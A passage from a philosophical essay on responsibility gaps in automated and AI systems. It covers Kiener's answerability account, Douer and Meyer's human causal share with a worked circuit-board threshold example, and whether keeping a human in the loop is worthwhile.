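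Someone is probably responsible in such cases. The engineer could have warned the manager, the manager could have asked for the test results, and the company should have made sure they talked. A manager who could easily have read the results was "in the position to understand" them, so the condition may be met after all. There would be a responsibility gap only if the manager had no reasonable way to find out and no one else had a duty to tell them.

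The conditions are more useful before a system goes into service, when a company can still check whether anyone meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn against assuming that official procedures are enough. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon may have to judge its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could take over its software, and signing a form does not give the general the ability to judge these things.

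### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. The argument depends on understanding responsibility as answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

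Kiener's main example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver took every reasonable precaution and deserves no blame, but denying any involvement to the parents would be callous. The parents are entitled to an answer, even if it is only that the driver was careful and could not have stopped. Most philosophers do not accept that a blameless person can be morally responsible in this way, and Kiener argues that the view best explains such cases but does not claim to prove it.

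If an automated lorry kills the child instead, its programmers, testers, safety consultants and user may all have contributed, and all had some obligation to prevent collisions. By Kiener's test, each is answerable. The size of a contribution may affect how strong the obligation to answer is, but not whether it exists. Kiener also rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death. An operator with a 5% share in the outcomes can therefore still owe a full explanation.

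Kiener accepts that abundance causes a problem, because investigators can't question everyone who contributed and it would be unjust to pick a few at random. One solution is for someone to volunteer to answer, which makes it fair to question that person. Investigators also don't have to choose at random. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to start with the people who bear more responsibility, and investigators could also start with those who know most about what happened.

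Kiener answers part of the original argument, because Matthias counts both the ability to explain oneself and being a fair target of resentment as kinds of responsibility. Someone worried about blame may still feel that this changes the subject. On blame, Kiener asks why we would still need it once people reliably answer for what they did. If their answers reveal carelessness, we can blame them for that. This is convincing for accidents in which everyone was careful, because blaming someone would then be unfair whether or not a machine was involved.

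### The manager who set the threshold

Douer and Meyer use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between a person and a machine. Their model can help with that, but it cannot determine who is responsible for the machine's part. That part includes earlier human decisions, such as where to set the threshold at which the machine classifies an item as defective. Douer and Meyer note that people program this threshold, and that it can reflect the priorities of the machine's designers or of the organisation that uses the machine.

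Suppose an inspector uses the strong system from the rectangle experiments to check 1,000 circuit boards, of which 400 are faulty. The inspector follows 99% of its red and green lights and overrules the rest at random. The factory manager thinks the system rejects too many good boards and changes its threshold so that the light turns red only on stronger evidence.

| | Original threshold | Manager's threshold |
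|---|---|---|
| Faulty boards that get a red light | 87% | 50% |
| Sound boards that get a red light | 13% | 1% |
| Faulty boards shipped | 53 | 200 |
| Sound boards rejected | 80 | 12 |
| Inspector's share | 8% | 11% |

The manager's decision almost quadruples the number of faulty boards shipped, but the inspector's share barely changes. About three quarters of the faulty boards now shipped would have stayed in the factory under the original threshold. For each of those boards, the manager and the inspector both have a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, because the board would not have shipped if the manager had kept the original threshold or the inspector had rejected it. But this inspector can't tell which green lights are wrong, while the manager could have tested the new threshold before using it.

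Whether the manager deserves blame depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The new threshold saves about 67 sound boards and ships about 147 more faulty ones, so it pays only if scrapping a sound board costs more than twice as much as shipping a faulty one. That might be true of boards for cheap toys, but not of boards for heart monitors. A manager who had worked this out could explain the decision to a customer more easily than one who only wanted to report less waste.

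We therefore can't infer from the inspector's small share how much other people contributed. Douer and Meyer's formula can't measure the manager's influence even if we apply it to the manager, because a threshold that never changes contributes no variation. An analyst would have to compare different thresholds, as in the table.

A small share of causal responsibility does not clear the operator of blame, because a careless supervisor can have the same share as a careful one. But it gives investigators a reason to find out who chose the machine, who configured it and what they knew about its errors.

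### Is it worth keeping a person in the loop?

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". American and British policies provide for human judgement or control over weapons, but an operator may add very little when the machine recognises targets better than the operator does. An organisation could then comply fully with the policy while the machine determined almost every outcome.

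They also think the arrangement can do harm. The operator may face legal liability, or feel guilty, over outcomes they hardly influenced. Some operators may lose motivation, while others may try to prove useful by interfering too often. Douer and Meyer therefore argue that society will have to choose between letting very capable machines act alone and limiting their development. This choice seems too stark. In their own model, an operator with an independent source of information can contribute more, so a designer could sometimes give the operator better evidence instead of removing them.

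A person who contributes little on average may be worth keeping because they may prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions a year, and ten of them would be catastrophic. An operator stops eight of the ten and wrongly stops 100 harmless decisions. If a catastrophe costs $10 million and an unnecessary stop costs $1,000, the operator prevents $80 million in losses at a cost of $100,000 plus their salary. The human share can't reflect the size of these losses. A person may also be there to handle situations that are new to the machine, which a share calculated from past decisions doesn't cover.

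This reply is strong if the operator stops eight out of ten. Bainbridge's work on vigilance and fading skills gives reason to doubt that, and Douer and Meyer point out that designers often keep people for unexpected events that those people can't handle. An employer can test this by staging realistic failures without warning and counting how many the operator catches. If the operator misses nearly all of them, the rare cases don't justify keeping the job as it is.

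Another reason to keep a person in the loop is so that someone will answer for what the machine does. On Kiener's account, even a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable, but that person doesn't have to sit at the last step. The manager can explain why the light was green for so many faulty boards, while the inspector can say only that it was green. A company that wants someone to answer for its system should name a person who understands it and has the authority to change it. Putting a powerless operator in the loop for this purpose creates a moral crumple zone.

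### Facts and purposes

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people can investigate, such as whether an operator could have noticed an error in time, whether a designer knew how often the machine failed, and whether supervisors catch rare disasters. Matthias's argument is strongest where the answers are no, and Nyholm's where they are yes.

Experiments can show how people assign responsibility, but not whether they are right. In those reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave a human more causal responsibility than an AI when both intended a harmful outcome, even if the human was further from it in the chain of events. The paper treats this as evidence against the responsibility gap, and the finding does suggest that people will find someone to hold responsible. But people also blame attentive drivers who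 had almost no time to act, so the fact that they blame someone doesn't prove that the person deserves it.

Other disagreements are about what responsibility is for. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. They could agree on every fact about a crash and still disagree about whether it left a gap in responsibility.

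Compensating victims may not require finding a guilty person. The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whose proposal Nyholm discusses, would have everyone who uses automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would pay the victims but leave what John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one is a suitable target. It seems better to leave that wish unsatisfied than to punish someone who could not have prevented the harm.

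Having no one to blame matters less when the purpose is to get an explanation. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), an article on an Oxford ethics blog, suggests that losing blame might do little harm in some areas of life, but that blame might still be valuable in others. A hospital may learn more from a doctor who can admit a mistake without fear of punishment, but when a company hides its test results, people have good reason to want more than an explanation.

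If the purpose is to prevent the next accident, the most important person to question is whoever can still change the system. In the factory, that is the manager, who could restore the original threshold before the next shift without waiting for agreement on who was to blame for the last faulty board.
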